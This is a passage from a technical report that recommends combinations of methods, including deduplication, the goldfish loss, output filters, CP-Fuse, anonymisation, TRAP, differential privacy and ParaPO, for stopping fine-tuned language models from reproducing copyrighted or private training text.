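For a small copyrighted corpus, such as one author's books, the best-supported combination is deduplication, the goldfish loss and an output filter. The developer should first remove exact and near-duplicates and plan to train for few epochs. The goldfish loss then limits memorisation while letting the model learn from nearly all of the author's prose. Abad and colleagues tested it with k = 16 on stories, training for 50 epochs, far more than most developers would use. The matches in the worst 5% of outputs averaged 85 and 120 characters for the two halves of the data, down from 1,316 and 1,142.

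A run of 120 characters is still about 18 words, so the developer also needs a filter. The filter can find matches using an exact index of the corpus, which takes few resources. Rewriting those matches should damage the prose less than banning single tokens.

CP-Fuse is an alternative to the filter when the corpus can be split into parts that don't overlap, as a collection of unrelated novels can. It suits Dennett's essays less well, because he retold the same story in several of them. Combining CP-Fuse with the goldfish loss reduced matches to between 21 and 26 characters, about the same as for stories the models had not seen.

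Private records need different protection, because their secrets are often too short for a ten-token filter to catch. The goldfish loss can miss them too. Even at k = 4, it drops no tokens from 32% of four-token phone numbers (0.75⁴). The developer should replace names and numbers before training, though Ramesh and colleagues warn that simple anonymisation is not enough. TRAP is the most promising addition if the model can learn the task from half of the records. Differential privacy is worth its drawbacks mainly when the developer needs a formal guarantee and has many records. It should then protect each person rather than each note, since one patient may appear in dozens of notes.

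None of these steps reliably stops a model from reproducing pretraining text that fine-tuning brings back. ParaPO is the most plausible remedy when the developer has no list of that text, because its effect extends beyond the passages it trains on. It should be applied after fine-tuning, which might otherwise undo its effect.

Nobody has tested these full combinations, and adding a second protection does not always help. When Szep and colleagues added preference training to a differentially private model, it was less well protected against repeated sampling than a model with preference training alone. A developer therefore has to test the finished system by prompting it with the openings of passages from the corpus, sampling many times, and checking for exact matches, near-copies and private details.
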